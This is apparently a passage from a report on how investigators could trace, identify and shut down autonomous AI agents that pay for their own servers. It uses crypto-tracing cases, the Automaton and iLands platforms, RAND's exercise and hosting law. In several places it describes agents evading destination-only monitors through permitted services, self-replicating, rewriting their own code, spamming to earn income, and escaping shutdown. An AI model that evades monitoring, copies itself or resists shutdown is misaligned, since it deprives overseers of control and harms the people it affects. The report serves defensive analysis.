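An identity check would have found nothing wrong, because the account belonged to a known customer doing legitimate work. But knowing the customer made the alerts much more useful, since the people who received them also had the training records. A host that saw only the network traffic would probably have blamed a hacker or a customer mining cryptocurrency on purpose.

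The firewall also had the advantage of being outside the agent's own software. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers a different safeguard that compares the destinations recorded by an agent's tools with a list of permitted ones. That check could have flagged ROME's tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that records destinations. It would have missed a tunnel that the agent opened with a shell command, a text instruction typed directly to the computer, and probably the mining too.

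Network monitoring can also miss misuse. Mining is fairly easy to recognise because it keeps processors busy and often involves connections to known mining services, but other misuse looks more like ordinary work. In the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a service they were allowed to use for downloading software. A monitor that checked only destinations would have allowed this traffic. To detect it, the monitor would have had to distinguish reading from writing.

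Rare events are also hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which run harmful agents. If its monitoring flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 90 harmful accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts will be harmful. The provider cannot reasonably close every flagged account, but it can contact the customers and examine the most worrying cases.

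Contacting the customer is a good test when a company has lost track of its own agent, because the company will usually want to stop it. An operator who is hiding may invent an explanation or abandon the server. If nobody is in charge, the reply may come from the agent.

The Chamber of Commerce is right that providers should look for abuse, but the proposed exemption would let them do this instead of checking identities. An exempt provider might detect an agent sooner and close its account, but then have only an unverified name to give the police. If the operator rented another server elsewhere, investigators would have to start again with whatever login and payment records the first provider had kept.

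## Following the cryptocurrency stolen from Bybit and Binance

A hosting provider that accepts cryptocurrency may have no reliable information about a customer except the address the payment was sent from. That address can be a good lead because bitcoin, ether and most other cryptocurrencies record every payment on a blockchain, a public ledger that is copied across thousands of computers and that nobody can edit unnoticed. Anyone can still look up a bitcoin payment from 2011, while hosts may delete login records within weeks.

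North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 and about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, in October 2026. In both cases investigators named the thieves within days and followed much of the money from address to address, but were far less successful at recovering it.

### How investigators group addresses

A cryptocurrency address is like an account number with no name attached. Whoever holds the matching private key, a secret number, can spend from it. One person can create any number of addresses, so the ledger shows where money went but not how many people were involved. Investigators therefore infer which addresses the same party controls, a method called address clustering.

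A single bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and it needs a signature from the key to each one. Suppose the ledger contains two payments:

| Payment | Spends from | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | One party probably holds the keys to A and B |
| 2 | B and C | One party probably holds the keys to B and C |

B appears in both payments, so A, B and C probably share a controller, even though A and C never appear together. If C ever received money from an exchange that checks its customers' identities, a subpoena to that exchange may reveal the controller's name.

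Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, pointed out this weakness in the 2008 paper that introduced the currency. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues showed how investigators could use it. They made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services to learn some of the addresses those services used. They then used clustering to extend their labels from about 1,000 addresses to more than 1.8 million.

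They also used a second rule. A bitcoin payer usually overpays and gets the difference back as change, often at a new address. An investigator who can tell which address received the change can add it to the payer's cluster and keep following the money. This rule involves more guesswork than the first. Meiklejohn and colleagues estimated that a simple version was wrong 13% of the time. They reduced the estimated error rate to 0.17%, partly by waiting a week to see whether the supposed change address received other payments.

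Even so, the refined rule at first produced an enormous cluster combining Mt. Gox, then the leading exchange, with the drug market Silk Road. A single wrong link merges two whole clusters, so small error rates add up. If a cluster depends on 200 links and each has a 99.5% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The rule about shared spending also fails for joint transactions, or coinjoins, in which strangers combine their payments into one. If payment 2 in the example was a joint transaction, B and C may belong to different people, and anyone who grouped them would connect C's owner to all of A's transactions.

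If five people each put in 0.1 bitcoin and five new addresses each receive 0.1, ignoring fees, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match the payers with the new addresses, and all of them fit the amounts equally well. Investigators can easily recognise many of these transactions by their equal amounts and leave them out of their clusters, which avoids a false accusation but does not reveal where the money went.

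Ether payments have only one sender, so investigators need other rules to group addresses. Exchanges commonly give each customer a separate deposit address, so two addresses that pay into the same deposit address probably belong to the same customer. In *Address Clustering Heuristics for Ethereum* (2020), Friedhelm Victor could group only about 18% of active addresses with rules like this.

### How often clustering is wrong

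Researchers rarely know who owns an address, which makes error rates hard to measure. Jonas Nick avoided this problem in *Data-Driven De-Anonymization in Bitcoin* (2015) by using a flaw that caused some wallet programs to reveal which addresses they held. He collected more than 37,000 wallets. Given one address from a wallet, the shared-spending rule found on average about 69% of that wallet's addresses.

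Nick's figure measures what clustering misses. False matches, where clustering includes addresses that belong to someone else, matter more to a suspect, and their frequency depends on the rules and the data. Malte Möser and Arvind Narayanan found in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2022) that careless use of change rules can still merge unrelated services. Commercial tracing companies add private information to their clusters, so outsiders cannot easily apply academic error rates to them.

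The reliability of cryptocurrency tracing became an issue in the American case against Roman Sterlingov, whom prosecutors accused of running Bitcoin Fog. The service mixed more than 1.2 million bitcoin between 2011 and 2021 to hide where they came from. Prosecutors relied partly on Reactor, a program made by the tracing company Chainalysis. In 2023 the company's head of investigations told the court she was unaware of scientific evidence for the program's accuracy. A defence expert from a rival company argued that the tracing was unreliable.

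The judge allowed the evidence in February 2024 although nobody had produced a published error rate. A jury convicted Sterlingov the following month, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison.

Besides the clustering evidence, investigators had traced the 2011 payment for Bitcoin Fog's web domain through several accounts to one at Mt. Gox in Sterlingov's name. He maintained that he was only a user of Bitcoin Fog. The defence had a fair complaint about Reactor, because a company that sells tracing to the police should be able to say how often it is wrong. But an unknown error rate matters less when investigators can check a cluster against other records. A cluster would be a poor basis for accusing an agent's operator without supporting login, email or server records.

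### Mixers, privacy coins and transfers between ledgers

Mixers such as Bitcoin Fog pool coins from many customers and later pay them out. Investigators can compare the amounts and times of payments entering and leaving the pool, but a busy mixer produces many plausible matches. The mixer's own records may show which match is correct. Dutch investigators who seized Bestmixer in 2019 obtained a year's worth of IP addresses, transaction details and chat messages. A joint transaction needs only a coordinator, who arranges it without holding the coins and may have much less for police to seize.

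Privacy coins hide information that bitcoin publishes. Monero, the best known, conceals the sender among decoys and hides the amount and the recipient's address. It was once much easier to trace than its users thought. *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (Möser and colleagues, 2018) identified the real source in about 62% of cases where earlier payments had used decoys. Monero's developers have since fixed the main flaws, so investigators should not expect similar results today. But the old payments remain on the ledger, and a method discovered years later can still expose them.

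Thieves also exchange one cryptocurrency for another, which moves the trail to a different ledger. This mainly slows investigators down, because they can still look for a payout on the second ledger that matches the time and value of the deposit on the first. Many of the services that make these exchanges also publish their transactions. In *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers* (2019), Haaroon Yousaf, George Kappos and Sarah Meiklejohn followed money between eight currencies this way, using about 2.8 million trades that one such service had published.

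### Bybit, February 2025

The hackers took about $1.5 billion in ether and related tokens from Bybit on 21 February 2025. North Korea had stolen about $800 million in all of 2024, according to TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* (2025).

TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, blamed North Korea on the day of the theft (*TRM Links North Korea to Record $1.5 Billion Record Hack*, 2025). It labelled the addresses that had received the money as holding stolen funds and began tracking every payment out of them. ZachXBT, an independent investigator, found that some of the money had been mixed with the proceeds of an earlier theft from another exchange. On 26 February, the FBI also said North Korea was responsible (Reuters, *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack*, 2025).

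The FBI named the group in five days, much faster than the five years between the first reports of fraud and the complaint that named Bogachev. But it had already tracked the group for years, and it did not name a person. When someone pays for a server from a new address, investigators have no earlier thefts to compare with the payment.

In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI listed about 50 addresses and asked exchanges and other companies to block payments from them. By then the money had spread across thousands of addresses. The notice does not explain how the FBI identified the thieves.

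Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, posted regular estimates of how much his company could still follow:

| Date in 2025 | Traceable | "Gone dark" | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| 21 April | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

The traceable share rose in March, which suggests that investigators had recovered some lost trails. It then fell by about 20 percentage points in a month. These are the victim's own estimates, and Zhou did not publish a method that outsiders could use to reproduce them. Still, they show that a trail can be lost and found again, so a single figure for the traceable share soon goes out of date.

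However, hardly any of the money was frozen. According to Zhou's last figures, investigators could trace about 18 times as much as had been frozen. COIN360 reports that security firms estimate that more than $1 billion was laundered. That is compatible with Zhou's figures, because money can pass through several currencies and services while investigators trace it.

Some companies refused to help. Bybit accused eXch, a service that exchanged cryptocurrency without checking identities, of declining to block the stolen funds. German police seized eXch's servers only at the end of April, more than two months after the theft. They also seized about €34 million in cryptocurrency and more than eight terabytes of data.

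### Binance, October 2026

The Binance hackers began at 20:05 UTC on 29 October 2026 and took most of the money in about 20 minutes. Estimates of the loss range from $6.34 billion to $6.43 billion because companies value the coins differently. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) attributed the theft to the hackers the FBI called TraderTraitor in the Bybit case.

The FBI also blamed North Korea on Saturday 31 October, two days after the theft (Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). It again published a list of addresses and asked companies to block them. Several platforms replied that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone's transactions (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

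Binance had a harder time establishing how the hackers got in. Martin (2026) reported in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* that the company first suspected an engineer's compromised laptop and later found what it called "additional points of breach". In November, Futurism reported that Binance, after further investigation, had described months of preparation by the hackers, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

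The hackers had also used a self-destruct mechanism that erased their tools and traces from Binance's systems as they went, but they could not erase their transactions from the ledger. This is the main advantage of a payment trail over the logs of a machine that an intruder, or an agent, controls.

By 2 November, the tracing company Elliptic had followed the stolen cryptocurrency through about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions. A new wallet came into use every 25 seconds, so any list of suspicious addresses would have been out of date within a minute. By 20 November, the count had risen to more than 27,000 wallets and 90,000 transactions on at least 16 blockchains. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought ordinary automation with human oversight was more likely than an AI agent. The ledger records only payments, so it doesn't show whether an AI agent made them.

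The ledger also does not record when a wallet changes hands. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen money to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If he is right, investigators who think they are watching North Korea may be watching someone else. They could make the same mistake with an agent's wallet if the operator sold it or the agent's software began using it without the operator.

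Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) gives Elliptic's account of where the money was on 20 November:

| Location | Value | Share of Elliptic's $6.43 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen or seized | $2.85 billion | 44% |
| Addresses linked to the theft | $2.35 billion | 37% |
| Everything else | About $1.23 billion | 19% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other two. Some of it may be traceable, and part of it may reflect price changes since the theft. The second row includes 18,270 bitcoin that the hackers took directly from Binance and had not moved. Anyone can see these coins in their 19 addresses, but only someone with the keys can move them.

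Joint transactions accounted for a small but growing share of the stolen funds. Elliptic had traced 2,310 bitcoin into them by 20 November, about 90% of it since the 17th. Three days later, it reported a total of 3,930 bitcoin, or $247 million (Reiner, 2026, *Binance hack*). Nearly all of it went through one coordinator, whose operator refuses to block stolen funds. The total was less than 4% of the theft, but the hackers still had billions of dollars to move.

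Elliptic has seen few signs that the hackers have turned the money into usable cash. By 13 November, Binance had replaced what its customers lost, mostly from its own funds and an emergency reserve.

### Who can freeze the money

Much of the $2.85 billion was in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to a currency such as the dollar. The company that issues a stablecoin can usually block an address from spending it, but bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could do this. Tether froze $971 million of its coins 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million of its own three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026).

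Most of the difference between the two cases comes from whether an issuer could freeze the stolen coins. Many of the coins taken from Binance had such an issuer. The Bybit hackers took ether, which does not, and less than 4% of it was frozen after two months. Issuers may also have become quicker to respond, but that would not have helped them freeze ether.

Later tracing added little to the total blocked. An executive at TRM estimated that the issuers had blocked about $2.4 billion in roughly the first hour, according to EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026). Binance counted about $3 billion the day after the theft. On 1 December, the figure was about $2.86 billion, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). These counts use different methods and prices, so the apparent fall may not be real, but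 a month of expert tracing had clearly not added another $1 billion.

Once the hackers have converted the money to bitcoin, investigators mostly have to wait for it to reach an exchange. An exchange can freeze accounts, and in many countries it must identify its customers. Criminals can also sell large sums there for ordinary money. Exchanges do not always notice these criminals. The journalism consortium ICIJ found that a Russian who laundered cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at the exchange HTX.

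Freezing stolen money does not return it to its owners. A security council for the Arbitrum blockchain made the clearest recovery by late November, moving about $32 million, or 0.5% of the total, out of the hackers' reach. Even that money remained locked until Arbitrum's members voted on what to do with it.

Binance went to court in Abu Dhabi to recover the rest. On 18 November it won a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion. The order covers about 26,000 addresses, and Binance can serve it on their unknown holders through the blockchain. On 1 December, the court gave the holders six weeks to hand over the assets and allowed Binance to seek enforcement in Singapore. The order should work on companies that hold frozen coins, but it gives Binance no practical way to make a hacker in North Korea sign a transaction.

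### The Colonial Pipeline ransom

In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the American east coast, paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, worth about $4.4 million, to the hacking group DarkSide. A month later, the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI had seized 63.7 of those bitcoin.

Colonial had told the FBI about the attack early, and agents followed the ransom on the public ledger to an address. The FBI then obtained a warrant and used the address's private key to move the coins. It has never explained how it got the key. The seizure recovered 85% of the bitcoin, which was worth only about $2.3 million because the price had dropped.

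Because the FBI had the key, nobody had to arrest the hackers, find an exchange or ask an issuer for help. Without it, the FBI could only have watched the funds, as investigators are now watching the 18,270 bitcoin from Binance. The case therefore supports seizing computers more than it supports tracing alone. An agent that makes its own payments must have some way to authorise them, so police who seize its server may find a key there.

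### Tracing a few thousand dollars in rent

An agent may need very little money by comparison. A powerful AI server might cost $14,600 a month, and at that price the amount stolen from Binance would cover the rent for about 36,000 years. The $32 million from Arbitrum would cover more than 180 years.

Nobody would mobilise the FBI, the Secret Service and three tracing companies over one month's server rent. Victims of large thefts raise the alarm within minutes, but rent that an operator pays with their own money has no victim to report it, so investigators would have no reason to look at the payment until they had found the server. Tether and Circle would also have nothing to freeze until someone gave them an address and a reason.

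Small payments are also harder to pick out. In mid-November, the Binance hackers moved 488,000 ether, worth $860 million, which was easy to spot on the ledger. A payment of $1,800 resembles thousands of others made the same day, so matching it by amount and time across a mixer or between ledgers would produce many more false leads.

The larger difference is that thieves who want dollars must eventually find someone willing to buy billions in stolen coins, while an agent or its operator can pay rent directly to a host that accepts cryptocurrency. The host may then sell the coins at an exchange to pay its own bills, but the exchange's identity check will identify the host instead of the customer.

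Investigators can instead trace the rent payments back to their source. If the operator bought the coins at a regulated exchange, investigators may be only a step or two from a name, as they were with the payment for Bitcoin Fog's domain. If the agent earned or stole the coins, the trail may lead to its customers or victims, who could know something useful.

Investigators can also trace later payments from the address that paid the rent. Rent is due every month, and an agent with several servers may pay for all of them from the same cluster of addresses, so one payment could lead to other hosts and to copies of the agent that investigators did not know about. Some hosts use a payment company that creates a new address for every invoice, so the ledger may show only that someone paid one of that company's many clients. The company can match the address to an invoice, but investigators have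 to know which company to ask, and they need its cooperation or a legal order.

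## Automaton, software that pays for its own servers

Automaton is free software for running an AI agent that has its own cryptocurrency wallet and pays for its own server. Sigil Wen released it in February 2026 under the name Conway Research. An automaton that earned enough to pay for its server could keep running after the person who started it lost interest or died, and investigators might then find nobody able to stop it. There is no good evidence that any automaton has earned that much, and one that did would leave an unusually detailed payment trail.

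According to the project's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, the program starts by creating a wallet, obtaining an access key and beginning work on a "genesis prompt", the first instruction from its creator. The agent then buys what it needs from Conway Cloud, a hosting service that rents out virtual machines, registers domain names and sells access to models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Conway Cloud takes stablecoins and does not require a person to open an account.

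As its credit runs down, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops less urgent tasks, and it stops when the credit reaches zero. An agent with spare money can start a "child" with its own wallet and instructions. An agent can also rewrite most of its own code, but not its "constitution", three rules against harming, spamming or deceiving people. The program logs every change so that the creator can check it.

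Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* points out that none of the parts was new. Conway's contribution was to combine them in an agent that has to earn money to keep running. Bankless adds that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud could sell servers this way at any real scale.

A person writes Automaton's first instruction, and the creator has commands for adding money and reading the agent's logs, although according to its documentation no human operator is required. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet lets an agent pay without human approval but does not make it independent, because whoever runs the servers or the model can still shut it down.

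### How an x402 payment works

Automatons can pay through x402, a standard from the American exchange Coinbase. It uses a web response code, 402 or "Payment Required", that has existed for almost three decades but that hardly anyone used. Based on the descriptions in Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* and Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, a typical purchase has four steps:

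1. The agent asks a website for something, such as data or computing time.
2. The website replies with code 402 and its terms, including the price.
3. The agent signs a payment authorisation with its private key and sends it with a second request.
4. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

The fourth step could mislead an investigator because the ledger lists the facilitator as the transaction's sender. The agent's address appears separately, as the signer of the authorisation.

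The ledger doesn't label x402 payments either, so researchers recognise them mainly by the facilitators' addresses. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) uses this method and warns that it can occasionally pick up other transactions. Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base, the Coinbase blockchain where automatons register. The largest handled 64% of the payments, so investigators would often know which company to ask first.

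### Whether any agent has paid its way

Wen said in February that thousands of automatons were running and constantly checking GitHub for new versions, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He also said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his credit cards. So a person was still paying for much of the computing. He was vague about which agents made money, saying that successful traders do not reveal their methods, but he could have published total earnings without revealing any strategy.

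*Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Tiphis, is written as "Fortune Cat", an automaton that had been on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours. According to the post, it had $7.61 in credit left, and all 371 child agents it had started were dead. The post lists "revenue models that actually work" but gives no earnings and ends by asking for tips. A person could have written it. It is unclear how many automatons, if any, are still running.

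In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state that a self-supporting agent's expected revenue over a given period must at least equal the combined cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They consider such agents a near-term possibility, but concede that evidence of agents covering their costs for long is limited.

In the best independent measurement, Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. Of these payments, 21% were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or money moved in a closed loop. Three wallets that paid themselves made 27 million payments, then all stopped within the same two seconds. Another 64% of the total stayed within a group of linked wallets. Despite this, supporters of x402 cite such counts as proof that agents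 have an economy of their own.

Only $187,861 can be shown to have gone to services in the main x402 catalogue from buyers outside the seller's own group. At the prices in the section on identity checks, that would rent about 13 eight-chip AI servers for a month. Half of the 624 catalogue sellers that had ever received a payment had each earned less than $4 in total. The true amount of independent trade could be as high as about $20 million, because many recipients cannot be identified. The study also would not detect an agent that earned its money through an ordinary website or by trading.

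iLands, a later platform whose agents also have to pay for their computing, provides a second test. In a statement that Smith (2026) reproduces, its founder, Kaixin Tang, said that more than 27,000 agents lived there, each using about 23 cents' worth of computing a day. Only 173 had run out of credit. This sounds like success, but new agents start with $3 to $10 of credit, enough for between 13 and 43 days at the average rate. Tang also said that the company was covering much of the cost itself. The total comes to about $186,000 a month, roughly as much as Ling and colleagues could trace to named services in nine months.

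Many of the agents looked for work by emailing strangers. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen offers in three days to do research for around $25. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, reports that the agents often wrote in their emails that they were not making any money.

Some agents did make a sale, and Bronsdon (2026) describes one in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*. An average iLands agent costs 23 cents a day to run, so $8 would keep it going for about five weeks, and an agent that does very little might survive on a few curious customers. An agent active enough to do serious damage would probably cost far more. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* reports that the platform had grown to 77,508 active agents by 23 October, but this is the number of agents with credit, regardless of who paid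 for it.

### What tests of models found

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from the third quarter of that year for the five best-performing models. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. They were improving, but only in controlled, simplified settings.

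Some of the tests involve obstacles that a service like Conway Cloud would remove. AISI describes one test in which the model must open an account with a large cloud company and another in which it must get past a simple identity check. An agent needs neither skill if a host accepts its stablecoins without checking who it is.

These results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents used several outside accounts and coordinated an attack over days. But OpenAI paid for the computing throughout, so the incident is little evidence of whether the agents could have kept themselves running.

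The evidence on how much agents can earn is also dated. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, including 3D modelling and architectural design, in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. They also note that few tests measure both what an agent earns and what it spends to earn it.

The newer *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tests how well agents spend money. It gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and 76 research questions for which they could buy data. Nine models fell for a seller's trap at least once, most often by paying twice or paying more than the list price. Claude Fable 5.2 wasted the least, an estimated $21 of every $100 spent, and GPT-6 Luna wasted the most, about $71. At those rates, Claude Fable 5.2 would have to spend about $127 to get $100 worth of useful purchases, and GPT-6 Luna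 about $342. An agent with only a few dollars a week could not afford many such mistakes.

### Tracing an automaton on paper

Suppose an automaton on Conway Cloud breaks into a small firm's website, and investigators use the firm's log to trace the attack to Conway or to the company that supplies Conway's servers. Conway should be able to match the virtual machine to a wallet. It may also have the creator's blockchain address, because the setup program asks for one.

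Investigators can then trace the wallet's first deposit, which probably came from the creator, the same way they would trace a rent payment. But Ling and colleagues note that companies managing wallets for agents often fund many customers' wallets from a single account. Investigators would then need the company's records to learn which customer the wallet belonged to.

Tracing the wallet's outgoing payments could lead investigators to copies of the automaton. An automaton funds the wallet of each child it starts, so the ledger may link parents to their children. It would not show a copy that somebody else paid for, or what an agent did with credits it had already bought from Conway.

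Money may also go back to a person. Qu and colleagues describe copies that share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer part of their surplus, and expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent agents because developers want to profit. An operator who collects the profits gives investigators a second trail, so one who released an agent as an experiment and never took any money would be harder to find.

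GitHub could also help, because if automatons check it for new versions, as Wen said, it receives the IP address of every machine that connects. Wen might be able to stop some agents by publishing an update that shuts them down, much as Sekoia used the PlugX worm's own delete command. But this would be unreliable because each automaton decides whether to upgrade.

Automatons are also supposed to register in a public directory under a standard called ERC-8004. Each entry identifies a wallet, not a person, so it is weaker than the IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 50,985 registrations on Base up to May 2026, from all kinds of projects. Only 15% had a valid description and offered a service, and 37% linked to no description at all. Some companies had registered thousands of agents and passed them on to other people.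 Investigators could use the directory to look up a wallet they already knew about, but not to count running agents.

The parties who could identify or stop the agent have different strengths:

| Party | What it may know | What it could do | If the agent moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who first funded the wallet | Who set the agent up, and its first instruction | Stop adding money, or stop the program if they control the machine | The first payment stays on the ledger |
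| Conway | The wallet, the machine's activity and requests to models | Delete the machine or cancel its credit | Drops out if the agent changes host |
| Company supplying Conway's servers | That Conway is the customer | Disconnect the physical server | Drops out if the new host uses another supplier |
| Model provider | The text of requests, probably under Conway's account | Refuse the requests | Drops out if the agent runs an open-weight model itself |
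| Stablecoin issuer | The same ledger as everyone else | Freeze the wallet's coins | Remains while the agent holds those coins |
| Domain registrar | Registration and payment details | Suspend the agent's web address | Remains while the agent keeps the address |

The person who funded the wallet is the best lead to a name, but may no longer be able to stop the agent. Conway, its supplier and the model provider could stop it almost at once, but may know only a wallet address. A freeze by the issuer works more slowly, because the agent can still use credit it has already bought. Suspending the domain would take down the agent's website and perhaps cut off its income, but the agent itself would keep running.

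An agent that ran an open-weight model itself would no longer depend on a model provider, but it would be much more expensive to run. Customers of a model provider share its chips and pay only for what they use, whereas renting one AI chip full-time costs about $1,800 a month. The $3.96 that the median x402 seller had earned would rent that chip for a little over an hour and a half. The agent could avoid most of this cost by paying another company to run the same model, but that company could then cut it off.

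An agent that leaves Conway still needs a host. The new company can also switch off the machine, if it is willing to, and the agent has to pay it, possibly from a wallet investigators are already watching. Qu and colleagues argue that control by hosts and governments will make self-supporting agents rarer but cannot prevent them entirely. Copies could survive if they started up faster than anyone shut them down. But each new copy would add to the rent, and the evidence so far suggests that most agents struggle to pay for even one.

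### Wen's case for openness and his critics

Wen argues that building agents like this in the open, where the community can watch how they develop, is safer than letting them develop behind closed doors. Openness does let anyone read Automaton's code and see how much it relies on one hosting company, and critics have been able to examine its constitution line by line. But public code does not show where copies are running or what they are doing, and anyone can download it and change the rules. Knowing how many agents are running and what they earn would help outsiders judge the danger, but Wen gave only a rough answer about the number and almost no information about earnings.

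Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected to the project's whole direction. He opposes agents that "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI", as Bankless quotes him, and wants Ethereum to provide guardrails. The developer Nader Dabit replied that progress in cryptocurrency has usually come from people building strange things before others saw the point. That is a reason to allow experiments, but Dabit did not explain in his reply who would stop one that went wrong.

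COAI's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* focuses on the constitution and argues that an agent that must earn money to keep running has an incentive to break its rules. It adds that declaring a system safe does not make it safe, especially if the system can edit its own code. Qu and colleagues raise a similar worry, that an agent seeking revenue may find that illegal work pays better. Neither gives an example of an automaton that broke its constitution to keep running.

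The iLands emails are the closest thing to a real-world test, although those agents run on different software. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, received about 40 in a week, and most asked for money in some way. Tang apologised and said that a review had found no instruction from the platform or any person to send them. If so, the need for income was enough to make the agents send large amounts of spam without anyone intending it. iLands then added an unsubscribe link, which it could do because all the agents sent their email through its platform.

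## The power to shut down an agent once it is found

iLands could restrain its agents because they all depended on its own platform. A government facing an agent on somebody else's server would first have to find a person or company with the power to stop it. RAND, an American research organisation, explored this problem in 2025 by asking officials and analysts to advise an imaginary US president during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents.

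### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, each with different participants. Participants played the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

In the first turn, an attack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Participants did not know who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, briefers told them that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computers worldwide and had begun taking control of factories. Nobody knew the agents' motives, and the agents did not communicate.

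The participants' advice depended on who they thought the attacker was:

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading |

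The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess about who was responsible might have ruled out the right response. Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised. But they also said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

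Participants mainly wanted a way to analyse AI models and attacks quickly, including finding an agent's owner and judging whether its release was an accident. They also wanted infrastructure that could survive such an attack, and a detailed plan, written in advance, for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. Every group wanted to shut down suspect machines selectively, but participants thought the government was poorly equipped to do so because private companies build and run most of them. Every group also wanted a back channel to China.

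The exercise is better evidence of what advisers would ask than of what a government would do. By RAND's breakdown, only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and one run had a single official among 12 people. The scenario also skipped the hardest step, identifying the attacker, because briefers announced who it was after a week. In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI took about a week just to connect their investigations, even though neither was hiding anything from the other.

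### Who may switch off a rented server

Suppose an escaped model is running on Amazon's cloud under a paid-up account, and someone reports it to Amazon. It is unclear whether Amazon could do anything, since running a model on a rented server is not a crime.

Amazon's right to act comes mainly from its contract. The standard customer agreement lets Amazon suspend an account immediately if the customer's activity threatens the security of Amazon's services or of other people, may be fraudulent, or could make Amazon liable. Its acceptable use policy bans breaking into other people's systems. Amazon can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. It could therefore immediately shut down an agent that had attacked someone, and could shut down any other agent within about a month. Other large hosts reserve similar rights.

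Whether Amazon would use these rights depends on the evidence. Its staff may not believe a stranger who reports an escaped AI, but logs of an attack from one of Amazon's addresses would give them something to check. A call from the model's developer would carry even more weight.

That company could also go to court. In extraordinary circumstances, American trade secret law lets a judge order the seizure of a stolen secret without warning the other side. However, the law is written for cases where a person took the secret by improper means, and it is unclear how a court would treat a model that had copied itself. If the model was open-weight, its files were never secret.

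A customer may object to losing a server. In January 2021 Amazon suspended Parler, a social network, for failing to remove violent posts. Parler sued, arguing that it should have had 30 days to fix the problem. The judge refused to make Amazon restore the service because the contract also allowed Amazon to act immediately. Parler was offline until the following month, when it returned with another host. An agent's operator might switch hosts much faster, because an agent is easier to move than a social network.

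The agent cannot sue, because the law does not treat it as a person. Some legal scholars argue that American law would allow a company with no human members, and an agent might rent servers through one. Such a company could object to a suspension, but it would need a licensed lawyer to represent it in US federal court. Investigators could then question that lawyer about the client.

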